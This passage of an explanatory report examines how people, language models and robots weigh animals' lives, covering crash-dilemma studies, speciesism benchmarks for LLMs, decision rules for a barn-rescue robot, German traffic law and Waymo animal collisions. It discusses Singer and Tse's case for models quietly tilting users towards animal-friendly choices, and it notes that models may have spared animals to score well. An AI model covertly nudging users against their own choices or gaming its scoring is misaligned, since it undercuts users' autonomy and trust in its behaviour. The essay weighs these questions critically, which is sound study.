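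The gap nearly disappears for driving choices. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, gave 85 people the same kind of choice as a realistic scene and as plain text. Half of them wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, and the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In a second experiment, another 93 people saw both formats through a headset. Across all versions, participants spared children in about 90 per cent of cases and old people in about 10 per cent. The clearest difference was that people in the second experiment valued the elderly more in the realistic scenes, perhaps because the virtual old man was hard to tell from a younger one.

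The researchers suggest that this stability arises because people in a traffic dilemma mostly compare the victims, whereas in the footbridge case a rule against killing conflicts with saving more lives. If that is right, the way a dilemma is presented changes people's willingness to break a constraint much more than it changes their ranking of victims, which would help anyone who wants to measure rankings cheaply. The comparison is imperfect because many of the footbridge studies also changed the question from what is acceptable to what the participant does.

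Severe time pressure does lead to more mistakes. In the 2017 experiment, cutting the time from four seconds to one raised the share of people who hit an obstacle when the other lane was empty from 2.8 to 12 per cent. Simply freezing doesn't explain this increase, because people tended to stay in the starting lane only when they had four seconds. If mistakes were equally common in every trial, they alone would lower the accuracy of the single-obstacle model from 91.6 to about 83.5 per cent. The actual figure was 80.8, so mistakes could explain about three quarters of the drop. In the 2019 experiments, preferences about age weakened similarly when people had between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds.

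The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that people stop thinking critically under the pressure of a collision, so their snap judgements are a poor guide to what a car ought to do. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, replied that choices made in four seconds were too consistent to be arbitrary. They added that they did not want cars to copy human behaviour without further thought. Consistency alone is a weak defence, since people can share a quick reaction that none of them would endorse on reflection. The 2019 results are a better defence, because people with unlimited time chose much as people with four seconds did. However, most of those with unlimited time also answered within about four seconds, so they had not used the extra time to reflect.

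The evidence that presentation makes little difference comes almost entirely from scenarios with human victims. One of the 2019 experiments included a dog, a goat and a boar, but the researchers reported the effects of presentation only for the people's age and sex. A driver who sees a horse in front of her might choose differently from someone who reads the word "horse".

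## How language models weigh one species against another

A language model's answers can rank species even though nobody wrote a ranking into it. Programs such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to predict words by training on a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers and, in some cases, on written principles. Human attitudes to animals can influence the model at any of these stages.

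### Text, ratings and principles

Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, explain that a language model learns which words tend to appear together, so it absorbs euphemisms and stereotypes about animals. Leach and colleagues found that, in English, the names of companion animals are more closely associated with words of concern than the names of food animals are. A model trained on English text can pick up this difference even if nobody ever wrote that horses matter more than chickens.

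The ratings can add to the effect or fail to remove it. If raters mark down an insult to an ethnic group but see nothing wrong with a cheerful account of a slaughterhouse, the model learns to avoid only the insult. Takeshita and Rzepka (2024), in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, found that the GPT models of the time did not reject speciesist practices, and noted that developers had tuned them specifically to avoid harm to humans. Instructing the models to avoid speciesism partly helped, especially with GPT-4. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, suspect that training text and tuning both contribute, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

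Some developers also publish the principles they train on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a "constitution" in January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that an Anthropic employee had already confirmed its use in training after a version leaked. Anthropic lists "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values Claude has to weigh, along with privacy, education and people's autonomy, and counts harm to "non-human beings" as a reason against an action. The list is unranked, so Claude has to judge how much a hen's welfare matters against a user's wishes, or against a horse's welfare. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that the model may not always live up to these ideals.

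The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for its models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, which it doesn't want its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A user who cares about hens can therefore tell the model so, but the model shouldn't overrule its instructions because of its own view of what is good for society.

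### Recognising speciesism and condemning it

Jotautaitė and colleagues built a test called SpeciesismBench from 1,003 short statements about using animals, such as "I love my new leather jacket made from genuine pig skin". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and human reviewers checked them. The researchers asked 17 models, including GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3, whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong.

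On average, the models classed 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong. Llama 3.3 70B classed the most as wrong, at 53 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the fewest, at 19 per cent. Newer models did not consistently class more statements as wrong. The share fell from 30 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 21 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4, and from 47 per cent in Gemini Flash 1.5 to 30 per cent in Gemini Flash 2.5.

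The models rated fur as wrong most often (49 per cent), followed by hunting (38), leather (30) and meat (28), an order that roughly follows Western custom. They rated 69 per cent of the statements about rabbits as wrong but only 27 per cent of those about sheep. This gap is weak evidence that the models rank rabbits above sheep, because people use the two animals for different things and the statements varied by both species and use.

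The test also counts every statement as speciesist, although that is disputed. Someone who praises a pigskin jacket may only think that pigs lose little by dying, which isn't speciesism in the narrow sense. The 34 per cent therefore measures how often models condemn ordinary uses of animals, not how they would choose between two animals in danger.

### A hundred dogs in a sinking boat

To compare language models with people, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models three tests that psychologists had used on humans. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, and each answered every question 50 times.

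On the Speciesism Scale, people rate six statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). An earlier sample of 1,122 Americans averaged 3.64. The models averaged between 1.84 (DeepSeek-R1) and 3.30 (Llama 4 Maverick), so all of them sounded less speciesist than the Americans in that sample. But Jaquet and colleagues found that the scale also measures general callousness, so a chatbot may score low because it was trained to sound kind.

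The sinking-boat dilemmas, scored as before up to a maximum of 14.96, gave the opposite result.

| Average preference for humans | Over dogs | Over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.24 | 4.58 |
| Adults | 9.89 | 12.30 |
| Qwen3 | 13.41 | 14.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.35 | 14.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.46 | 14.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Four of the models let 100 dogs drown every time. As with the adults, that could mean strict priority for humans or just an exchange rate above 100 dogs per human.

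When choosing between one dog and one pig, the models mostly had no preference, and three of them gave the neutral answer all 50 times. Both adults and children had clearly favoured the dog. This is the study's closest comparison to the horse and the hens, but each boat held only one animal, so it doesn't show whether the number of animals matters.

In the third test, a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same disease and there is medicine for only one. The text describes each as having high or low mental capacity, and both as equally able to suffer. Another version compares two humans, and another compares two chimpanzees. An answer of 1 means definitely saving the first individual named, 4 means both choices are equally right, and 7 means definitely saving the second. The human averages come from 296 Americans.

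| First or second | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, both high | 1.72 | 4.00 (all seven) |
| Human or chimpanzee, both low | 2.08 | 4.00 (all seven) |
| High human or low chimpanzee | 2.05 | 1.00–1.72; Llama 4.00 |
| Low human or high chimpanzee | 2.65 | 5.86–7.00; Claude and Llama 4.00 |
| High human or low human | 3.24 | 1.00–2.36; Llama 4.00 |
| High chimpanzee or low chimpanzee | 2.89 | 1.00–1.98; Llama 4.00 |

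People put the human first in every comparison between species, but five of the seven models put a clever chimpanzee before a less able human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that mental capacity affects the models' choices more than species does. That would also fit the models' choices in the boat scenarios, if they treated the human as cleverer than the dogs, and a dog and a pig as about equally clever. Such a model would probably save one horse over one hen if it treated the horse as cleverer.

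The evidence for this reading is weak. The dilemmas mention almost nothing about the patients except their mental capacity, and the researchers warn that a model may give weight to whatever a question emphasises. They suggest repeating the test with an irrelevant trait, such as cuteness, in the same prominent place. The models' training data probably also included the questionnaires.

Two features of the method make the answers look firmer than they are. First, when a model gave an invalid response, the researchers asked again until they got a valid one, so the results exclude any refusals. In one survey of people, refusals made a twentyfold difference to the value of a chicken. Second, 50 answers from one model all come from the same system, unlike answers from 50 people. If all 50 agree, the model is consistent on that wording, but another wording might change every answer.

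### Farmed animals, pets and horse meat

Models no longer treated dogs and pigs alike when they wrote freely. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to continue phrases such as "Killing a pig..." and "Eating a dog...". For pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with the phrase or discussed it neutrally 59 per cent of the time on average, though Gemini objected to 71 per cent of these prompts. For cats, dogs and dolphins, the models refused about 95 per cent of the time. They rationalised the violence in 19 per cent of the continuations about farmed animals and 0.6 per cent of the others.

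The same models mostly objected to false or demeaning generalisations about animals, such as "Fish don't feel pain." So their different treatment of pigs and dogs doesn't seem to come from a belief that pigs feel nothing. It may simply follow custom, since in human writing a recipe usually follows a phrase about eating a chicken but not one about eating a dog.

In October 2023, Singer and Yip Fai Tse asked chatbots to analyse the ethics of a farmer who poisons his neighbour's meat farm, changing only the species. *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually failed to mention animal welfare when the victims were chickens, pigs, cows, fish, shrimp or horses, but not when they were dogs or cats. Customs differ on whether horses are food, but the models treated them like chickens and pigs, perhaps because the question described a meat farm.

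Singer and Tse tried again with newer models in November 2025 and found an improvement. ChatGPT listed the suffering of poisoned fish as an ethical issue. GPT-5.1 included animal welfare in six of ten attempts when asked for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues. But the chatbots would still give recipes for any animal except cats and dogs.

### Calculating a model's exchange rates

Several teams have tested language models on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 favoured humans over pets, while Llama 2 was close to neutral. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found strong preferences for humans and for larger groups in many models, though some model families had different priorities from people. As in the original game, the only animals in these tests are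 cats and dogs.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a way to calculate exchange rates. From a model's choices between outcomes such as "N units of X", it estimates how much utility the model assigns to each, then fits a curve for every good:

- U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each good. One horse equals however many hens have the same utility. If a is 1 for both animals, and b is 3 for horses and 1 for hens, then one horse has a utility of 3, and so do about 7.4 hens. Adding 10 to both values of b doesn't change this answer. Varying the number of each good avoids the problem with the driving scales.

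Another problem is that the logarithm makes the step from one hen to two count as much as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas a utilitarian would count the second step a thousand times as much if the hens were alike. There would also be no single exchange rate between two species if their values of a differed. If a were 0.5 for hens and 1 for horses, one horse would equal 55 hens, but ten horses would equal about 5,460, or 546 per horse.

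*Utility Engineering* suggests a goat as one possible common unit, but the rates it highlights compare human lives. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and those in China below lives in Pakistan. A developer probably wouldn't choose that order, so the result supports the idea that models can acquire rankings nobody intended.

### What models do during a task

A model that condemns animal cruelty when asked about it may still book an activity that involves it. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to book holiday activities for customers who never mentioned animals. In one scenario, a request for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville returned seven options, two of which involved bullfighting.

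An agent choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to that rate, at 64.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each avoided them only 19 per cent of the time. The researchers also swapped prices and ratings and reversed the order of the options, so price, rating and order don't explain the result. But they deliberately made the harmful option the best match for each request. A human travel agent might well have booked harmful options such as a bullfight too, but nobody has yet tested this.

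The activity seemed to matter more than the species. Models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They scored near zero on protecting horses, both for New York carriage rides and for the Melbourne Cup. Models scored higher on activities whose public coverage focused more on animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). This result is tentative because there were only 13 scenarios, but it is consistent with models having learned from training text which uses of animals people criticise.

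*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models would use fuel to spare animals in a simulated harvest. The models directed tractors. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without losing any fuel or go round it, which usually took two units from a tank of about 200. Hitting a rock took ten units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they could use the controls.

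When the instructions listed morality among the things the team would be scored on, GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4 per cent of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini killed 98.8 per cent. Terra also brought in the best harvest, so sparing animals did little to reduce its yield. When the researchers removed morality from the instructions, every model ran over at least 84 per cent of the animals. Even with morality included, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 39. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. The models may also have spared some animals in order to score well, since the instructions listed morality as a criterion.

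All nine models killed wild animals, such as boars and opossums, more often than farmed ones, such as pigs and chickens. The researchers think the models were protecting the farmer's property. This doesn't necessarily contradict the opposite result in the text-completion test, because the "non-farmed" animals there were cats, dogs and dolphins, and most people care more about dogs than opossums. The evidence for the gap is weaker for some models than for others. Terra, for example, killed only three animals, all boars.

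Refusals were a problem here too, and the researchers excluded Claude Opus 5 because a content filter left 26.5 per cent of its encounters without an answer. The two benchmarks also rank models differently, which a single score for how well a model treats animals would hide. Of the four models tested on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel-agent benchmark and worst on the tractor benchmark.

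### Training models to give animals more weight

Developers can change these tendencies, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40 per cent for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison favours the documents, which gave the model about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples on unrelated subjects.

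*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that later training in helpfulness causes similar erosion, which standard benchmarks for helpfulness and safety don't detect. A company could therefore remove a model's concern for animals without noticing. Training a model to reason about animal suffering need not make it preachy. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), models trained this way gave animal suffering more weight where it was relevant, but answered a question about setting up software without mentioning animals.

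The wording of the training text may matter too. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) contrasts plain statements, such as that an animal is trapped in a ventilation shaft, with hedged ones about sensor data suggesting its "possible presence". It also offers pairs of answers that use similar words but reach different conclusions, to test a model's stance rather than its vocabulary. All this work aims to increase concern for animals in general, and none of it teaches a model how to choose between a horse and five hens.

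### Whether developers should correct the bias

Singer and Tse argue in Nautilus that language models should consider animals' interests. Developers work to remove biases against groups of people, but Singer and Tse see no comparable effort for animals. Models already plan meals, and may soon stock refrigerators or design menus for schools and hospitals. A model that supplies factory-farmed meat without question reinforces the practice, and if models are used that widely, a small change in their responses could affect millions of animals.

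They don't want a household robot to impose a vegan diet, because that would interfere with the family's autonomy, and the robot would soon lose its market, so the animals would gain nothing. But they think it would be ethically problematic for such systems not to try to "tilt the balance to some degree".

National Review's *Peter Singer Decries AI “Speciesism”* (2025) rejects the idea of speciesism as misanthropic, because it likens treating an animal as an animal to racism. This objection responds to the claim that humans and animals deserve equal consideration, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot should offer recipes for pig and refuse them for dog, since neither animal is human. Consistency alone doesn't favour Singer and Tse either, because a developer could achieve it by allowing the dog recipes.

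A more serious objection is that even if Singer is right about animals, a chatbot is not the place to press the point. The scale that makes the tilt attractive to Singer and Tse worries OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic warns that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could have an outsized effect on society. It also doesn't want Claude to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance.

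Singer and Tse can answer that models have no neutral setting. A model that helps to cook pigs but not dogs already reflects a contested ethic, and it reaches just as many people as an altered one would. This is a good reply to the claim that leaving models alone keeps them impartial, but it doesn't show that a developer may replace the majority's ethic with a minority's, particularly if users can't see the change. A meal planner that openly offers a lentil dish beside the chicken leaves the family to decide. Quietly making the chicken recipes harder to find would take that decision away from them, and Anthropic's rules against hidden agendas seem to forbid it.

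Correcting facts is easier to defend. A model that tells a farmer that debeaking hurts hens is reporting evidence, and the farmer can still decide what to do about it. Businesses can also choose their own values openly. When Brazilek and colleagues told AI travel agents that they worked for a company that favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the models avoided harmful options more often, by 48 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 94 per cent of the time. If a company gives no instructions about animals, its customers still get the developer's default.

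## Rules a machine could follow when animals' lives conflict

A developer who wants to choose that default deliberately needs a rule for weighing one animal against another. Suppose the fire service sends a robot into the barn instead of the neighbour. The robot has time to bring out either the horse or the crate of five chickens, and its programmers must decide in advance how it will choose.

### Five rules in the burning barn

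| Rule | What the robot has to know | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | The number of animals on each side | The hens |
| Expected welfare | Years of life left, welfare per year, pain in the fire, and how likely each estimate is | The horse, narrowly, if only lost years count |
| Scale fitted to public choices | Which animals people save, and how numbers change their answers | Probably the horse |
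| Strict priority by group, then numbers | Which group each animal belongs to | The hens if all animals form one group, the horse if its group ranks higher |
| Compromise between moral theories | What each theory recommends, how likely it is to be right, and how much it says is at stake | Either |

A head count is the easiest rule to program and to check. But a robot that followed it would rescue six mice before five horses, and it would leave a person in a fire to save two hens. Nobody would buy a robot that did this, so a usable head count has to put humans first. That makes it a strict priority rule with two groups, humans and all other animals.

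To apply the expected-welfare rule, the programmers need the value of a chicken-year. The four sets of figures compared earlier put it between 0.51 and 0.91 of a horse-year, using the pig as a stand-in for the horse. If the programmers think all four are equally likely, the average is 0.66, so the hens stand to lose 13.2 units and the horse 15. The robot therefore brings out the horse, although the highest estimate alone would favour the hens. When the two sides are this close, choosing the wrong one loses little. The greater danger is that all the estimates are wrong in the same direction, because the robot would then make the same mistake in every barn.

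A fitted scale would probably favour the horse too, since five of the six survey rates for chickens and cows do. Researchers would first have to put the question to the public. The robot's choices would then reflect whatever influenced the respondents, which might include the fact that they ride horses and eat chickens.

Under strict priority, the robot's choices depend almost entirely on how its programmers group animals. If companion animals rank above farmed ones, the robot saves a horse before any number of hens, but it also saves a hamster before a herd of cows. If mammals rank above birds, it saves a mouse before a thousand parrots. Treating all animals as one group avoids these results but brings back the case of the six mice.

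The programmers may not want to rely on a single moral theory. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people can often treat doubt about morality like doubt about facts. Someone comparing two options would multiply how much better one is than the other according to each theory by the probability that the theory is right, then add up the results.

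Suppose the programmers give a 70 per cent chance to the view that equal welfare counts equally, and 30 per cent to Kagan's hierarchy, under which a hen's welfare counts half as much as a horse's. If a chicken-year is worth 0.9 of a horse-year, the hens lead by 3 units under the first view (18 to 15) and the horse leads by 6 under the second (15 to 9). Multiplying each lead by the probability of its view gives 2.1 for the hens and 1.8 for the horse, so the robot brings out the hens.

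But the hierarchy specifies only that a horse counts twice as much as a hen, so the programmers could write the values as 1 and ½, as above, or as 2 and 1. With the second pair the horse leads by 12 units (30 to 18), which is worth 3.6 after multiplying by the hierarchy's 30% probability, and the robot brings out the horse. Neither theory gives a reason to prefer one pair of numbers to the other. If each theory instead gets a share of the vote equal to its probability, the choice of numbers doesn't matter, and the hens win by 70 to 30. But a theory on which almost nothing is at stake can then outvote one on which the result is a disaster.

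Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, propose a looser compromise for cars. They deny that machines can reason morally, so they have designers decide beforehand which facts about a situation matter. The car then balances the claims of everyone it might harm, using decision rules that can fit several moral positions. The claimants they consider are human. To use the method in the barn, a designer would first have to decide how strong a hen's claim is compared with a horse's, which is the original question.

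### A dog, a person and a 5 per cent risk

The robot in the barn is certain to succeed, but a car usually has to act on probabilities. Sütfeld and colleagues raised the case of a car that must either kill a dog for certain or take a 5 per cent chance of injuring a person.

Under an expected-value rule, the car spares the dog only if the injury counts as less bad than 20 dog deaths. If the chance of injury falls to 1 per cent, the break-even point rises to 100 dog deaths.

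"Injury" covers everything from a bruise to paralysis, so the car needs a number for each degree of harm, and much depends on where those numbers come from. In the boat study, most adults saved one person over 100 dogs. If someone thinks a human death is worse than 100 dog deaths, and paralysis is at least a fifth as bad as death, then by their values paralyzing a person is worse than killing 20 dogs, and the car should hit the dog.

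The welfare estimates lead to a very different answer. Suppose the dog has ten years left and each is worth 0.44 of a healthy human year, the figure for pigs in *Weighing Animal Welfare*. By dying, the dog would lose the equivalent of 4.4 healthy human years. A woman with 40 healthy years ahead would lose all 40, so a 5 per cent chance of killing her is an expected loss of 2. By this calculation, the car should accept that risk to spare the dog.

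Hardly anyone would accept that. A utilitarian can point out that the sum leaves out her family's grief and the fear such a car would cause, and perhaps that 0.44 is too high. With Grilo's figure of 0.051, the dog would lose only half a unit, so the car would hit the dog. But it would still spare the dog if the person faced a 5 per cent risk of an injury that cost her five healthy years, because her expected loss would be only a quarter of a unit.

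A car that gives people strict priority would never spare a dog if doing so put a person at any risk, even a one-in-a-million chance of injury. That rules out braking hard with traffic behind, as well as risky swerves, because the car behind may not stop. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, and in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in six of those 48 the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

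The obvious fix, a threshold below which the car ignores risks to people, has two problems. If the car's makers set the threshold at one in 10,000, the car would treat risks just above and just below that level completely differently. Small risks also add up. A fleet that met a million dogs and accepted a risk just under the threshold each time would injure about 100 people, and a regulator who saw that total would not ignore it.

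The makers could instead use an expected-value rule with a very high exchange rate, such as 10,000 dog deaths for one serious human injury. At ordinary levels of risk, the car would behave almost as if it followed strict priority, but its behaviour would change smoothly as the risk shrank. Its makers would have to admit that some number of dog deaths outweighs a person's serious injury.

The other rules do badly here. A head count of deaths always spares the dog, because it ignores injuries. A scale fitted to choices between certain deaths doesn't contain the ratio the car needs. A compromise between theories can end up following only one of them. If the programmers give even a 1 per cent chance to a theory on which no number of dogs could matter as much as a person's safety, the stakes under that theory may outweigh those under all the others.

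### Whether to copy the public

The case for fitting a machine's priorities to public opinion is mainly political. People have to share the road with driverless cars, and a company's engineers have no special authority to decide whose dog dies. Pedestrians and pet owners can also predict what a car will do more easily if it behaves as most drivers would. And people may reject cars that make choices they find appalling. After a Waymo killed a well-known cat in San Francisco in October 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that a city supervisor wanted counties to be able to vote on banning driverless cars. If those cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, banning them because of a cat's death would lead to more people being hurt.

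These are good reasons to find out what people think, but they don't show that a machine should copy their views. The Moral Machine's players were volunteers clicking through a game, which is very different from a vote after public debate. Any simple published rule is predictable, and "people before animals" is easier to predict than 20 fitted numbers. To be accepted by the public, a company only has to avoid choices that people find intolerable, which leaves it many other options.

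Copying the public's views also repeats their mistakes in every car, whereas a human driver who thinks hens feel nothing endangers only the hens she meets. Majority decisions also get some of their authority from the losing side having taken part, and animals have no say. Infants can't vote either, but parents and courts speak for them, whereas in a survey of people who eat chicken, nobody speaks for the hens.

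Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to inferring what is right from what people prefer. The fact that most people would save the horse supports no moral conclusion without a moral premise. A designer could supply one, such as "Machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values", but they reject that premise because people often behave badly and most people cheat a little.

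Designers who claim only to observe people's behavior are usually making moral choices too. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street, so its behavior depended partly on who chose the location. They make the same point about the Moral Machine, whose designers left race out of the scenarios. That omission makes the results incomplete as a description of a culture's preferences. If the results were meant to guide cars, leaving out race was an ethical decision, and the remaining preferences should have been examined just as critically. The scenarios also left out farmed animals, so the results could not show any bias against hens.

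A defender can argue more narrowly that, where reasonable people still disagree, a machine on public roads should follow priorities that most of them accept. This doesn't commit her to copying cheats. But she then has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and she can't settle that by appealing to public opinion.

Another possible defence is to average many people's preferences, which cancels out random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a chicken-year is really worth 0.9 of a horse-year, but eating chicken leads everyone to put it 0.4 too low, with some random variation besides. The average of a million answers will be very close to 0.5, and the robot will leave the five hens behind when it should have saved them. Kim and colleagues add that even a mathematically well-behaved formula for combining preferences still only summarises preferences. The "utility" in such a formula measures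 what people want, including what they want out of prejudice, whereas classical utilitarians meant happiness or some other good that matters in itself.

Correcting people's factual errors is more promising. Myers and colleagues found that people's judgements about torturing animals closely followed their beliefs about how much each animal can feel. Researchers could keep the weight that people give to feeling and replace their beliefs with the best available evidence. For example, suppose someone must choose between saving a horse with 15 years left to live and saving five hens with four years each. She values a year of an animal's life in proportion to how much she thinks it feels, and she thinks a hen feels 0.3 times as much as a horse. The hens' remaining years are then worth 6 horse-years, so she would save the horse. If the evidence supported 0.9, they would be worth 18, and by her own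 standard she should save the hens.

This would remove a mistake without imposing anyone else's values on her. It wouldn't help with people who dislike hens for no reason or don't care what hens feel. It would also weaken the political case, because the corrected priorities belong to a hypothetical, better-informed public and may surprise real pedestrians. Designers could reduce that problem by publishing the evidence and asking people again. If most people still preferred the horse after learning that hens feel nearly as much, the designers would know that the difference was one of values.

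Survey evidence is still useful to designers who don't want machines to copy the preferences it records. Kim and colleagues recommend using ethical principles to set the conditions an action must meet, and observation to check whether it meets them. If a car should avoid causing needless distress, its makers have to find out what distresses people, and a survey about pets is a reasonable way to do that.

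### Rules that governments and researchers have written

Germany has come closest to writing such a rule into law. In June 2017, a commission appointed by its transport minister published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. The seventh gives human life the highest priority and requires programmers, as far as the technology allows, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The ninth forbids distinguishing between potential human victims by features such as age or sex, but none of the rules forbids ranking animals by species.

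The seventh rule settles a choice between certain harm to a dog and certain injury to a person. It is less clear about the 5 per cent case, because 19 times out of 20 nobody would have been hurt even if the car had avoided the dog. The rule also groups animals with property, so it doesn't settle whether a car should hit a horse or a parked lorry.

In 2021, the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must aim to avoid and reduce damage. If they cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, they must consider how important each one is and put human life first. The 2017 rule had also put minor injuries to people ahead of animals, whereas the act seems to leave some room for weighing a person's bruise against a horse's death. The act doesn't rank one animal against another. German civil law states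 that animals are not things but mostly applies the rules for things to them, so an engineer who needs a legal measure of a horse's importance might well end up using its price.

British law distinguishes between horses and chickens, but only after an accident. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver whose car injures a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog must stop, but the list doesn't include cats or chickens.

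*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. A robot has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals and other robots, and the researchers score its behaviour against a ranked list of norms. In the list they call "Utility", the robot should first minimise the number of humans harmed, then animals, then robots.

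The name is misleading, because a utilitarian would let a large enough loss to animals outweigh a small loss to a person. Rosen and colleagues defend the order partly by citing research showing that people care most about humans, an argument that is open to the objection from Kim and colleagues. They also argue that human welfare is more complex than animal welfare. That might justify counting a human's loss as larger, but not putting it first no matter how many animals are harmed.

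To turn the order into a score, the benchmark gives the lowest norm a weight of 1 and calculates each higher weight from the ones below it:

- weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) ÷ β

Here β is the smallest difference in behaviour that the researchers treat as significant, for example 0.01. With that value, robots get a weight of 1, animals 200 and humans 20,200, so harm to a person counts 101 times as much as harm to a dog. A robot minimising expected weighted harm would hit a dog to avoid a 5 per cent risk to a person, but it would accept a risk to the person below about 1 per cent to spare the dog. The weights therefore allow trade-offs between people and animals, and only imitate strict priority.

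Under the formula, how much risk to a person is acceptable for a dog's sake also depends, oddly, on whether the list includes robots. Deleting robots gives animals a weight of 1 and humans 200, so the switch point falls to 0.5 per cent.

In the barn, a robot with the "Utility" list saves the hens, because the list puts all animals in one group and there are five hens and only one horse. It would also drive the horse into the flames to save them. Another of the benchmark's lists ranks avoiding direct, personal harm to an animal above minimising the number harmed, so a robot following it would refuse to do this however many hens were in danger. That is stricter than most people are, since 80 per cent of participants in one of the studies by Caviola and colleagues approved of killing ten pigs to save 100.

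Writing a list of norms doesn't ensure that a machine will follow them. On the standard switch problem, where 1 is a perfect score, a program trained only to reach its goal scored 0.037, worse than one moving at random (0.297). A program that also lost reward for breaking the norms scored 0.935.

### What driverless taxis do when an animal appears

The San Francisco cat was KitKat, who lived in a shop in the Mission District. Waymo said that he "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to Mission Local (2025). A video that Mission Local later described shows him under the stationary car, near a front tyre, for about 25 seconds before it drove off. Two witnesses told Mission Local that he had first stood in front of the car for about seven seconds. A woman was also crouching beside the car to coax him out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting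 child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The car didn't have to choose between victims, since waiting a little longer would apparently have harmed nobody.

Weeks later, another Waymo in the city hit a dog, which reportedly had to be put down (KTVU, *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*). Detecting an animal isn't always enough to avoid hitting it. When a Waymo killed a small dog in San Francisco in 2023, the company's initial review found that the system had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it (Guzman 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*).

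American companies have to report many such collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Several of Waymo's reports to NHTSA describe similar collisions. In Tempe, Arizona, in January 2025, a pet came through a gap in a queue of cars and into the path of a Waymo doing 21 miles an hour. In Austin that September, a cat came out from behind a parked car late one night, and another pet came out from in front of a parked car at 2.45 in the morning. In another report, the car braked heavily for a small dog and touched it with a front tyre while stopping. In Los Angeles in May 2026, a Waymo slowed for an animal that ran from the kerb but still hit it.

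Lack of time is a weaker explanation for a case in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9569* describes a Waymo travelling at 30 miles an hour that hit a dog lying motionless in its lane one night in December 2024. The dog may already have been dead, but a car that can't recognise a motionless dog might also fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

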